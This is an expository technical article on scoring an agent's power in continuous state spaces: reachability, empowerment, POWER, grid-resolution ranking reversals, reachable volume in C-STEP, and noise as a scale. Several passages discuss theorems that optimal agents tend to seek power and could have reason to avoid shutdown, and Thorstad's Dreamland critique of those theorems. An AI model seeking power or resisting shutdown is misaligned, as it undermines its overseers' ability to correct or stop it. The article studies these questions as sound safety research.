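# Measuring an agent's power in continuous state spaces: grid resolution, noise and the choice of measure

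## Three scores of power, and why counting fails in a continuum

In research on artificial agents, an agent's power is what it could bring about from its current situation, whether or not it ever does so. Several research groups compute a number for this in each situation. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) uses such a number to keep a simulated drone away from walls. AI safety researchers use similar numbers to penalise agents for destroying options, and to study whether agents with very different goals would all have reason to gather power. Three scores are common. Reachability is the number of states an agent can get to. Empowerment is how much information its actions can carry into its future. The average optimal value is how well the agent could do, averaged over many goals it might have.

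In a model with finitely many states, such as the squares of a board, all three scores rely on counting. But a robot's position and speed are real numbers, and there are infinitely many positions between any two. Something else must then replace the count, and the choice of replacement can affect how situations rank.

### The finite setting

The usual model is the Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step. The process has a set $S$ of states (the situations the agent and its environment can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function that assigns a number to each state or action, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.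 A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy achieves from state $s$ under the reward function $R$.

An agent in a corridor of five cells can move one cell left or right, or stay put, at each step. Within two steps it can reach all five cells from the middle, but only three from either end. Within four steps it can reach all five from anywhere, so the count means little without the horizon, which is the number of steps the agent has.

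Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, work with a graded version. They define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount rate for travel. A state that the agent can reach for certain in two steps scores $\gamma_r^2$, and an unreachable state scores 0. At $\gamma_r = 1$ the formula gives the probability of ever arriving. Their aim was to stop agents from doing needless damage, and a penalty for losing access to one reference state turned out to be too blunt, since it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. They therefore averaged the loss of reachability over all states, giving each state the weight $1/|S|$, where $|S|$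 is the number of states. In the corridor, with $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the average reachability is 0.884 from the middle and 0.819 from an end.

### Empowerment

Empowerment comes from information theory, and its building block is entropy, the uncertainty about a random quantity before anyone observes it. In bits,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits. The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$ is how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, where $H(Y|X)$ is the uncertainty that remains.

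Now let $X$ be the agent's action, or a whole sequence of actions $A$, and let $Y$ be the state $S$ in which it ends up, or the agent's sensor reading of it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, survey a measure that Alexander Klyubin and two co-workers introduced in 2005:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(S;A).$$

This is the channel capacity from actions to outcomes, the largest mutual information between the two that any distribution over actions achieves. It measures only what the agent could do, so the agent need not choose its actions from that distribution.

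In a discrete world without chance the formula collapses into a count. Each action sequence has one outcome, so knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty and $H(S|A) = 0$. What remains is to make $H(S)$ as large as possible, and entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. Hence

$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2(\text{number of reachable states}).$$

For two steps in the corridor, this gives 2.32 bits from the middle and 1.58 from an end. Salge and colleagues reproduce a larger case, a maze of 10 by 10 squares in which the agent can step in four directions or wait. Its five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares). Open floor would allow 61 squares. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent could get from any square to any other, so every square would score $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, and the score could not be used to tell them apart.

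Randomness lowers empowerment below the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Suppose each of two actions has a different target state, and each reaches its own target 90% of the time and the other's 10% of the time. Both states are still reachable, but empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

### Average optimal value and POWER

Neither the count nor empowerment refers to anything the agent might want. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, begin from goals instead. They take a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, a reward prior, which stands for the range of goals an agent might have. The average optimal value of a state $s$, written $V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)$, is the mean of the optimal values $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ over all reward functions $R$, weighted by their probability under $\mathcal{D}$. For each goal one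 finds the best the agent could do from $s$, and then one averages over goals. This quantity has two defects as a measure of control. It usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and it credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, over which it no longer has any say. A second definition, which they write in capitals, repairs both:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

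Suppose the prior draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, which the agent can never leave and which often stands for shutdown, the average optimal value is 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$. POWER is 1/2 in both cases, the average of a single draw. If the agent can choose between two states and remain in the one it prefers, its POWER is 2/3, the expected larger of two draws. With $n$ such states, it is $n/(n+1)$. If the agent can remain in only one of two states and must leave the other after each visit, its POWER at $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 0.59, because it can collect the second state's reward only every other step.

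POWER and empowerment can disagree even on very small examples. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon, and they give an environment in which one state's empowerment keeps changing as the horizon alternates between even and odd numbers of steps. They also construct two states with equal empowerment at every horizon. From the first, the agent can choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently, while from the second, the choice of stop determines the destination. POWER under independent, identically distributed rewards is higher for the first state. They concede that measuring the information that actions carry about whole trajectories could fix empowerment in this case.

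Reachability and goal-based scores are more closely related. Krakovna and colleagues compare their measure with attainable utility, which averages the change in optimal value over a finite set of equally weighted reward functions. If each state has its own reward function, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cannot collect the reward twice, then each optimal value is the reachability of the corresponding state.

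### What the count takes for granted

These formulas give every state equal weight, so their results depend on how the modeller lists the states. Thorstad (2026) gives an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. It starts with a model in which shutdown is one terminal state, and replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can roam but never leave. Each state represents something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the theorems of Turner and colleagues, entering the network tends to be optimal if it is large enough. Under the formula above, one shutdown state has a POWER of 0.5, while 99 states in which the agent can settle at will have a POWER of 0.99.

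Thorstad poses this as a dilemma for anyone who argues from such theorems that agents will resist shutdown. They must either accept that agents would go off to Dreamland, or reply that its states are nearly alike and that a sensible agent would value them alike, which means no longer using the number of states as a guide. The second option is the interesting one for measuring power, because it implies that states should be weighted and that the weights should come from something other than the list of states.

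Turner and colleagues know that the result depends on the prior. For example, a prior that rewards only shutdown gives shutdown the highest POWER. They therefore shuffle which state gets which reward in every possible way, and say that one state has more POWER than another for "most" priors if it has the higher POWER in at least as many shuffles as the other does. But this is still a count, and they note in a footnote that some of the shuffled priors may be likelier than others in practice. Their theorems cover only finite state spaces.

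### Real-valued states

Three mathematical concepts help explain what goes wrong in a continuum. A metric assigns a distance to each pair of points. A measure assigns a size to each region so that the sizes of separate regions add up. Length, area, volume and the number of points in a region are all measures. A density describes how concentrated probability is around each point, so the probability of an interval is the area under the density over that interval.

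Counting fails in a continuum because the interval from 0 to 1 has as many points as the interval from 0 to 2. Both contain infinitely many points, and doubling each point in the first pairs it with a point in the second, with none left over. An agent that can travel twice as far therefore gets no higher score from counting.

The graded version of reachability also fails. If random disturbances spread the agent's next position over a density, then a single point, having no width, has zero probability of being hit exactly, over any number of steps. $R(x;y)$ is then zero for every $y$ except $x$ itself. Without disturbances, $R(x;y)$ is positive for infinitely many points, but the weight $1/|S|$ is zero. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the zero probability of hitting an exact point as a reason to abandon hitting times (the number of attempts before the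 agent arrives at a given state) in continuous spaces. It also points out that several established notions of a "central" state, one from which many others are easy to visit, make sense only when states and actions are discrete.

Treating all states as equally likely does not solve the problem with counting, because "equally likely" has no meaning in a continuum until someone chooses a measure. For a robot whose speed lies between 0 and 2 metres per second, the probability of moving slower than 1 metre per second is 1/2 if all speeds are equally likely, but 1/4 if all kinetic energies are equally likely, because energy grows with the square of speed. Both descriptions cover the same states, and the range of possible speeds gives no reason to prefer either.

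Entropy inherits the difficulty. Its continuous counterpart, differential entropy, puts a density $f$ in place of the probabilities and an integral in place of the sum:

$$H_{\text{diff}}(Y) = -\int f(y)\log_2 f(y)\,dy.$$

The differential entropy of a uniform density over a region is the logarithm of the region's size. An interval 1 metre long gives 0 bits and an interval of half a metre gives −1 bit, even though uncertainty in the ordinary sense can't be negative. Measuring in millimetres adds $\log_2 1000$, about 10 bits, to each figure. As the density shrinks towards a single point, the differential entropy goes to minus infinity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through this case for actions with Gaussian noise. Mutual information doesn't depend on the units, because it is a difference of two such entropies and the change of units cancels. It is also never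 negative, although it becomes infinite when the agent controls a continuous outcome exactly.

In a continuous state space, POWER needs a prior that specifies how the rewards of neighbouring points are related. If every point of an interval had its own independent reward between 0 and 1, any stretch of the interval, however short, would contain points with rewards as close to 1 as one likes. An agent that can pick any point in a millimetre would then do as well as one that can pick any point in a kilometre. Specifying such a prior requires a definition of which points are neighbours, which a set of states alone does not provide.

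### A strip and a square

The obvious approach is to cut the space into square cells of side $h$, the grid size, and count the cells an agent can reach. Suppose an agent can reach any point of a strip 10 metres long and 0.1 metres wide from state A, and any point of a 2 by 2 metre square from state B. We place the grid so that a corner of each region sits on a corner of a cell, and count every cell the region enters. The table shows each count with the corresponding deterministic empowerment, and the POWER under independent uniform rewards for an agent that can settle in any cell it picks.

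| Grid size $h$ | Cells: strip (A) | Cells: square (B) | Empowerment in bits: A, B | POWER: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3.32, 2.00 | 0.909, 0.800 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 25 | 4.64, 4.64 | 0.962, 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 400 | 6.64, 8.64 | 0.990, 0.998 |

On the coarse grid A is the more powerful state, at $h = 0.4$ the two tie, and on the fine grid B's count is four times A's. This is a ranking reversal, meaning that the order of the two states changes with the resolution. As long as the cells are at least as wide as the strip, the strip's width doesn't affect its count, which grows like $10/h$, while the square's count grows like $4/h^2$. All three scores reverse together because on a grid each is an increasing function of the same count. The gap in POWER is also smaller on the fine grid than on the coarse one, as both values are closer to 1.

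Each verdict is correct under a different measure. A has the wider reach by distance, because the strip contains points 10 metres apart, while no two points of the square are more than 2.83 metres apart. B has four times as much area. A coarse grid responds mainly to length and a fine one to area, so a modeller who picks $h$ for convenience has in effect chosen between the two measures.

The grid's position affects the count, as does its size. If the grid is shifted so that a line runs lengthwise down the middle of the strip, the strip's count doubles. Salge and colleagues describe the same problem on a line, where an agent moves by 0.2 in either direction and the modeller rounds its position to the nearest whole number. An agent starting from 1.5 can end up in cell 1 or cell 2, but one starting from 1.0 always ends up in cell 1. The agent therefore looks more empowered at 1.5, although the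 line is the same everywhere.

### Where a scale could come from

We need a rule for how much each region counts, or how small a difference is worth counting, so that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of grid. The literature offers several candidates, one of which is volume. For vehicles with deterministic motion, Daubt and Redder score a state by the logarithm of the volume it can reach, which ranks B above A. This requires coordinates in which volume is meaningful, and choosing them is already a substantive decision when a state combines positions and speeds.

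Noise is another candidate. Real systems always have some, and it limits how finely one can tell outcomes apart. A computer simulation of a deterministic system has no natural noise level, as Salge and colleagues point out, so the modeller has to supply one.

Goals can also set the scale, because few goals require one exact point. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes an approach by Heitzig and Potham in which a goal is a set of states, and power depends on how capable a person would be of attaining each goal if they pursued it. A set of states can have positive probability even when every single point in it has probability zero. This approach still requires choosing which goals to include and how to weight them. For example, Ji and colleagues use a reward prior for finite spaces in which the spread of each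 state's reward depends on a baseline distribution over states, which they set to uniform.

The last candidate is the resolution of the agent's sensors and the precision of its motors. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that their rounding example would not be an artefact if the agent really sensed its position in whole numbers. If an agent's position sensor reports only which one-metre grid cell it is in, $h = 1$ is a property of the agent, which can distinguish 10 outcomes in the strip and 4 in the square.

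## Power as the volume of what can be reached

Volume, which here includes length on a line and area in a plane, is the candidate closest to counting. If an agent can reach 400 square cells with sides of 0.1 metres, the reachable area is 4 square metres. A finer grid gives a larger count of smaller cells, so the area stays about the same. Like a count, volume never falls when the agent gains new places to go, and the volumes of separate regions add up. It also requires no assumption about noise or about what the agent wants. The agent can reach 4 square metres from state B and only 1 from state A, so B is the more powerful state by this measure.

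The ratio between two volumes also doesn't depend on the units used for each axis. Suppose lengthwise positions are in metres and crosswise positions in centimetres. The strip becomes 10 by 10 and the square 2 by 200, so the square still has four times the area. A score based on the longest distance within each region would rank them differently depending on the units. With metres on both axes, the strip scores higher, at 10 to 2.83, but in the mixed units the square scores higher, at 200 to 14. Volume's advantage here matters for robots, because their states combine positions, speeds and angles, which have no common unit.

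### From empowerment to volume

Ordinary empowerment is infinite for a machine whose actions determine a continuous outcome exactly, so it can't rank that machine's states. Daubt and Redder therefore drop the outcome's entropy given the action, which is minus infinity without noise, and score each state by the entropy of the outcome alone. They argue that a little noise of the same size everywhere would subtract the same constant from every state's score and leave the ranking unchanged.

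Their method, C-STEP (short for Continuous Space-Time Empowerment for Physics-informed safe reinforcement learning), applies this to vehicles. The state $x$ of a vehicle changes at a rate $f(x,u)$, where $u$ is a control signal such as the thrust of its motors. The vehicle starts at $x_0$, and $X(T)$ is its state after a time $T$, provided that it has hit nothing on the way. The score is the largest differential entropy that any distribution over control signals can give to this final state:

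$$\mathcal{E}_T(x_0) = \max_{p(u(\cdot))} H_{\text{diff}}\big(X(T)\mid x(0)=x_0\big).$$

Daubt and Redder prove that this equals $\log \lambda(\mathcal{R}_{T,\text{free}}(x_0))$, where $\mathcal{R}_{T,\text{free}}(x_0)$ is the set of states the vehicle can reach without a collision and $\lambda$ is volume. They assume that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the state changes $f$ by at most a fixed multiple of that change. A standard theorem on differential equations then guarantees that each control signal leads to exactly one final state. They argue that some distribution over control signals therefore spreads the final state evenly over the reachable set, as if one drew a final state at random from the set and then picked a signal that leads there. No other distribution does better, because the uniform density has the largest differential entropy of all densities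 on a given region, and that entropy is the logarithm of the region's volume.

With areas in square metres, state A scores 0 bits and state B scores 2 bits. A different unit would shift both scores equally, so only the 2-bit difference between them is independent of the unit.

The exact volume is usually too hard to compute, so C-STEP estimates it by sampling. The algorithm picks random control signals, simulates the path each one produces, and sorts the final positions by whether the path hit an obstacle. It then draws a convex hull around the reachable positions, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. It groups the final positions of the colliding paths into clusters, draws a hull around each cluster, and subtracts the volume of these hulls from the volume of the first.

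A convex hull can be much larger than the region an agent can reach. An agent at the corner of an L made of two strips, each 10 metres long and 0.1 metres wide, can reach about 2 square metres, but the hull of the L covers about 51. If walls cause the shape, many simulated paths will crash and end in the gap between the strips, and the subtraction will remove much of the excess. The excess stays if the shape comes from how the agent moves, because no paths then end in the gap.

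If the horizon is long, every path may end in a collision, and if it is short, the score contains little information. Daubt and Redder suggest setting it to the time the vehicle needs to stop from its top speed.

### A reward for room to move

The purpose of the score is to make a vehicle that learns by trial and error more careful. Daubt and Redder start from an ordinary navigation reward $r_d(x)$, which is $e^{-d}$ at a distance $d$ from the target, and multiply it by a logarithm of the reachable volume:

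$$r(x) = r_d(x)\,\log\big(c\,\lambda(\mathcal{R}_{T,\text{free}}(x))\big).$$

They call the constant $c$ a safety coefficient, although smaller values make the vehicle more cautious. The logarithm is zero when the reachable volume is $1/c$ and negative below that, so a smaller $c$ makes the agent lose reward in more places. (The paper gives $c$ itself as the threshold for a positive reward, which doesn't match the formula.)

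Simulated drones were trained to fly past an obstacle whose width and position varied, and each was tested on 100 maps. The threshold volumes in the table follow from the formula if lengths are in metres.

| Reward | Volume at which the logarithm is zero | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation only | none | 82% | 6.56 s |
| $c = 10$ | 0.1 m³ | 89% | 6.91 s |
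| $c = 1$ | 1 m³ | 92% | 7.77 s |
| $c = 0.5$ | 2 m³ | 99% | 7.63 s |

The drone with $c = 0.5$ also spent 86% less time within 0.1 metres of an obstacle than the drone with the plain reward. In a separate maze with a short narrow route and a long wide one, the agent with the volume term took the wide route and the agent without it took the narrow one.

With 100 maps, chance could easily produce a gap of seven successes, but is unlikely to produce one of 17. So the volume term probably helps, at least at its strongest setting. The experiment is weaker evidence that volume is the right measure of power. Daubt and Redder compared their reward only with the plain one, and acknowledge that they did not run significance tests or compare it with the best existing safety methods. A term that rewarded the width of the free space, or just the distance to the nearest wall, might have worked as well.

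The reward depends on the unit of volume, although the ranking of states does not, so a value of $c$ is meaningful only with a unit. Since $\log(c\lambda) = \log c + \log \lambda$, switching from cubic metres to cubic centimetres multiplies $\lambda$ by a million and has the same effect as multiplying $c$ by a million. Either change adds about 13.8 to the natural logarithm in every state. Adding a constant to every state's reward would not matter, but the logarithm is multiplied by $r_d$, so the reward rises by about $13.8\,r_d(x)$. This gives reaching the target much more weight relative to keeping room to move.

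### Reachable volume in linear systems

For one class of systems there is an exact formula. In a linear system the state changes at the rate $\dot{x} = Fx + Gu$, where the matrix $F$ describes how the state evolves on its own and $G$ describes how the controls push it. Suppose the agent has a limited energy budget, so that the integral of $|u|^2$ over the time $T$ can't exceed 1. The states it can reach then fill an ellipsoid, whose shape depends on a matrix called the controllability Gramian:

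$$W_T = \int_0^T e^{Ft} G G^\top e^{F^\top t}\,dt.$$

The half-lengths of such an ellipsoid's axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $W_T$ (*Controllability and Observability*, Stanford lecture notes, 2001). The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant, so the volume is $v_n\sqrt{\det W_T}$, where $v_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions.

For example, a 1-kilogram trolley on a straight track is controlled by the force that pushes it, and its state is its position and speed. Here $\det W_T = T^4/12$, and the reachable area is $\pi T^2/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.91 for one second and 3.63 for two.

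The starting position and speed don't appear in this formula. They shift the ellipse without changing its size, because the effect of the controls adds to whatever the system would have done anyway. A volume score therefore can't rank the states of a linear system with an energy budget. It can rank designs, such as two places to mount a motor, but differences between states have to come from obstacles, as in C-STEP, or from limits or nonlinear behaviour.

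The determinant can also hide the fact that a machine can barely move in one direction, because a long reach in another makes up for it. For example, an ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 0.1 has the same area as a circle of radius 1.

### Changes of scale

Measuring in feet rather than metres multiplies every volume by the same factor. More generally, a change of coordinates $\phi$ turns the volume of a region $\mathcal{R}$ into

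$$\lambda(\phi(\mathcal{R})) = \int_{\mathcal{R}} \left|\det D\phi(x)\right| dx,$$

where $D\phi(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$ at $x$. For a linear change this matrix is the same everywhere, so all volumes grow or shrink together and the ranking stays. For a nonlinear change the factor varies from place to place, and the ranking can reverse.

Suppose a device that controls the frequency of a tone can produce any frequency from 1 to 3 kilohertz in one state and from 10 to 15 kilohertz in another. The intervals have lengths of 2 and 5, so the second state has more power. On a logarithmic scale, which is how musicians measure pitch, the lengths are $\ln 3 = 1.10$ and $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$, so the first state has more. Changing the scale reverses the ranking, even though the device and the sounds it can produce stay the same.

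Speed and kinetic energy can likewise rank the same two ranges differently. For a 2-kilogram vehicle, the range from 0 to 3 metres per second is wider in speed than the range from 4 to 6, but it spans less kinetic energy, 9 joules against 20.

Some coordinates suit a purpose better than others, and position in metres is a sensible choice for avoiding walls. This is a reasonable defence of using volume in C-STEP, but it depends on what matters to the drone's designers. It offers little help with a general-purpose agent whose state also includes temperatures, prices or the contents of a computer's memory.

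### Which coordinates count

Volume depends even more strongly on which coordinates the modeller includes. If the strip narrows to a line 10 metres long, its area is zero and its log-volume is minus infinity. A square with sides of 1 millimetre then has a larger area than the line, however long the line is. One could measure the line by its length instead, but a length in metres cannot be compared with an area in square metres.

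Flat sets are easy to produce by accident. If the state description includes a clock, the clock shows one particular value after a fixed time, whatever the agent has done, so the reachable set has no thickness in that direction. The set reachable from any state then has zero volume, and all states get the same score. The obvious remedy is to leave out coordinates that the agent can't influence.

Coordinates that the agent can influence only slightly are more troublesome. Suppose the agent's motors can warm the room by up to 0.1 degrees from state A and by up to 0.01 degrees from state B, and that it can choose its position and the warming independently. With temperature included, A has a volume of $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$ and B has a volume of $4 \times 0.01 = 0.04$, so a temperature difference that nobody would notice has reversed the ranking. Changing the unit of temperature doesn't help, since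 it multiplies both volumes by the same factor. This property allows volumes to be compared when coordinates have different units, but it also means that rescaling a trivial coordinate can't reduce its effect on the ranking.

C-STEP avoids these problems because its algorithm records only the final position of each path, although Daubt and Redder's definition and proof concern the volume of the full set of reachable states, including speeds. The initial speed still matters, since it affects where the drone can go, but the final speed doesn't. A point therefore counts the same whether the drone can stop there or can reach it only while racing towards a wall.

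Dropping a coordinate can also change the ranking. An agent that can reach a 4-metre range of positions and, independently, a 0.5 metre-per-second range of speeds has a volume of 2, while one with ranges of 2 metres and 2 metres per second has a volume of 4. If only position is measured, the first agent ranks higher, with 4 metres to the second's 2.

### Getting back to nearly the same state

Relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues designed to discourage side effects, depends on which states an agent can still reach as well as on how many. It compares the current state $s$ with a baseline $s'$, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and averages the losses:

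$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

In the measure proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, gains in reachability don't cancel losses. They contrast this with empowerment, which could stay the same if an agent replaced a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, since one set of options would replace another. Volume can also hide such losses. Suppose an action takes the agent from state A, where it can reach a strip of 1 square metre, to state B, where it can reach a region of 4 square metres that doesn't overlap the strip. Its reachable area grows, but it can no longer reach any point of the strip.

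In a continuum this penalty needs two additions. An integral with a base measure has to replace the average over $|S|$ states, and the agent needs credit for getting close to a state, because with random disturbances it may have no chance of hitting a state exactly. Krakovna and colleagues provide for the second in an appendix on large state spaces. They choose a distance $\delta$ between states and define

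$$R_\delta(x;y) = \max_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma_r)\,\gamma_r^t\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(s_t,\,y)}\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps of policy $\pi$. An agent that sits exactly at $y$ earns 1 at each step, one that is nearby earns somewhat less, and one that is far away earns almost nothing. If $\delta$ is infinite between any two different states, the formula reduces to the original one, with credit only for exact hits.

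The appendix leaves the choice of $\delta$ open, and the result depends on it. Let $\delta$ be the distance in metres divided by a tolerance $\ell$, and suppose the agent has unlimited time, so that only the closest point it can reach matters. The total reachability of the whole plane from a state is then

$$\text{area} + \text{perimeter}\times\ell + 2\pi\ell^2$$

for any convex reachable region. The first term comes from points inside the region, and the other two from points around it that the agent can approach. The strip has an area of 1 and a perimeter of 20.2, and the square has an area of 4 and a perimeter of 8. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres, B is ahead by 4.86 to 3.08. With a tolerance of 1 metre, A is ahead by 27.5 to 18.3, because its long thin region brings the agent near many more places. The two states tie at about 0.25 metres.

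Unlike volume, then, this score can change its ranking if the unit of length changes but the formula for $\delta$ does not. However, a tolerance gives a sensible score even to a strip of zero width, which volume does not. It can also have a practical meaning, such as how far a vase can stand from its original place before anyone minds. One could instead define distance as the time the agent needs to get from one state to another.

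Krakovna and colleagues make two suggestions that could supply a base measure, although they aim to make the method practical, not to extend it to a continuum. The first is to average over a set of representative states instead of all states. In a continuum, the rule for picking representatives would serve as the base measure. The second is to give each state a weight learned from human feedback, since people care more about being able to return to some states than to others. The measured size of the reachable set would then depend on what people value.

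### Volume as a measure of freedom

Philosophers and economists had already faced this choice when they tried to measure freedom. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter argued that freedom depends on how much action is open to a person, regardless of the actions' value. Cote (2021) explains the measure in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*. Carter starts from Hillel Steiner's formula for a person's freedom, $F/(F+U)$, where $F$ is the number of acts that nobody prevents the person from doing and $U$ is the number that others prevent. Because space and time are infinitely divisible, both numbers could be infinite. Carter therefore picks a smallest unit of time and a smallest volume of space, and counts acts as paths through the resulting grid. He weights each act by how much space and time its foreseeable effects occupy, so a person who can start an avalanche by clapping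 gains more freedom from clapping than someone who can't.

Carter's grid, like any other, has an arbitrary cell size. Cote asks in a footnote why a grid is needed, since one could directly measure the region of space and time that a person and the effects of their acts could ever occupy. This would replace Carter's count with a volume.

If volumes replace the counts in Steiner's ratio, the unit cancels, unlike in C-STEP. Dividing the volume a drone can reach by the volume it could reach without obstacles would also cancel the unit. But such a ratio measures how little obstacles restrict an agent, so a drone that can hardly move would get the maximum score in an empty room.

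The economist Robert Sugden objected that no metric for action is neutral between values. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter (2021) replies that a measure can be value-free in the sense that its definition contains no ethical terms, even if the reasons for choosing it are ethical. Carter accepts that the reasons for measuring the physical extent of action may be ethical. Volume as a measure of power could be value-free in the same sense, since its definition doesn't mention goals, although the choice of coordinates may well depend on them.

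Economists have listed properties that a ranking of options should have and proved which rankings have them. Xu (2004), in *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice*, derived ranking by volume from three such properties, the axioms of Symmetry, Monotonicity and Invariance of Scaling Effects. A linear budget set contains every combination of goods that a person can afford at fixed prices. With two goods it is a triangle, and its area measures the person's freedom of choice. This is the most direct argument for using volume, but it applies only to budget sets, and not everyone accepts its axioms.

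Kolm, in *The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets*, disputes one of them and half of another. He proposes drawing a ray from the origin and measuring how far along it the person can afford to go. This measure can disagree with volume. Suppose one person can afford up to 2 units of either good, and another can afford up to 20 units of the first or 1 unit of the second. The areas of their budget sets are 2 and 10, so the second person ranks much higher by volume. But along the ray where the quantities of both goods are equal, the first person can afford 1 unit of each and the second only about 0.95. Kolm's method also requires choosing the direction of the ray.

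Vannucci and Savaglio (2009), in *On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments*, extended the analysis from triangles to all finite unions of convex sets. They conclude that only "quite unusual conditions" justify ranking freedom by volume, and suggest that this may help explain why welfare economists have largely ignored the method. One reason to doubt it is that flat sets have no volume. A person with a voucher that they must spend in full can choose any point on a line segment between two goods. The segment has no area, so ranking by volume gives them no more freedom than someone who must accept a single fixed bundle. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, showed that different sets of plausible axioms produce different types of ranking.

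*Freedom counts* (2025), a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries, found that a large majority ranked sets of options by rules based on size, though the rules varied considerably. This gives some support to using size in general, but it doesn't settle how to measure size in a continuum.

Some sets can also be compared without measuring them. In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) describe each option by several quantities of which more is always better, such as life expectancy and mobility. One set dominates another if, for every option in the second, the first contains an option at least as good in every respect. They call the dominance strong if the first set can also match a whole box of combinations, however small, that the second can't. Adding a single isolated point may not be enough, because they want a gain in freedom to be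 noticeable.

This comparison doesn't depend on scale. Replacing a quantity by its logarithm keeps the order of its values and turns a small box into another small box, so the result stays the same. For positions in a room, where no direction is better than another, the corresponding test is whether one reachable set contains the other. If it does, the larger set has at least as much volume in any coordinates. But many pairs remain unranked. If the strip and the square share a corner and run along the same walls, each contains points outside the other, so neither state ranks higher.

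## Empowerment: letting noise set the scale

Reachable volume gives full weight to differences that no instrument could detect. In the warmed-room example, a difference of less than a tenth of a degree reversed a ranking. Empowerment, originally defined as a channel capacity, counts a difference only to the extent that it can be detected through the noise. The noise scale therefore sets the resolution, as the cell size does on a grid.

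### Exact control has infinite capacity

Salge and colleagues explain the need for noise with a channel that simply copies its input. The agent picks a real number $a$, and the outcome is $s = a$. Knowing $a$ fixes $s$ exactly, so $H_{\text{diff}}(S|A) = -\infty$. If the agent draws $a$ uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, then $H_{\text{diff}}(S) = 0$, and

$$I(S;A) = 0 - (-\infty) = \infty.$$

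A real number has infinitely many digits, so an agent that could place an object exactly could encode a whole library in the object's position, even on a track one millimetre long. An observer who could measure that position exactly could read the library back.

Restricting the agent to a finite list of actions makes empowerment finite but doesn't help rank states. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, simulated a pendulum with 125 possible three-step action sequences. Without noise, any state from which all 125 lead to different endpoints would have an empowerment of $\log_2 125$, or 6.97 bits, even if the endpoints were very close together.

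Now suppose that the ruler's reading has a random error, spread evenly over a range of width $w$. If the track is 10 metres long and $w$ is 0.1 metres, the agent can use 101 positions spaced 0.1 metres apart, and each reading identifies the position. It can't do better by using the positions in between. The readings cover at most $10 + w$ metres, so their entropy is at most $\log_2(10+w)$, and the error accounts for $\log_2 w$ of it. The capacity of a track of length $L$ is thus

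$$\log_2(L + w) - \log_2 w = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{L}{w}\right)$$

whenever $L$ is a whole multiple of $w$. This gives 6.66 bits for an error of 0.1 metres and 9.97 bits for an error of 1 centimetre. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 3.3 bits, without limit.

### Why noise can replace a measure on states

The cancellation that makes mutual information independent of units also works for any invertible relabelling of the outcomes, even a nonlinear one. Under a smooth change of coordinates $\phi$, the entropy of the outcome becomes

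$$H_{\text{diff}}(\phi(S)) = H_{\text{diff}}(S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\left|\det D\phi(S)\right|\right],$$

and the entropy of the outcome given the action grows by the same expected value. Once the noise and the available actions are given, the modeller therefore needs no separate rule for how much each region of the state space counts.

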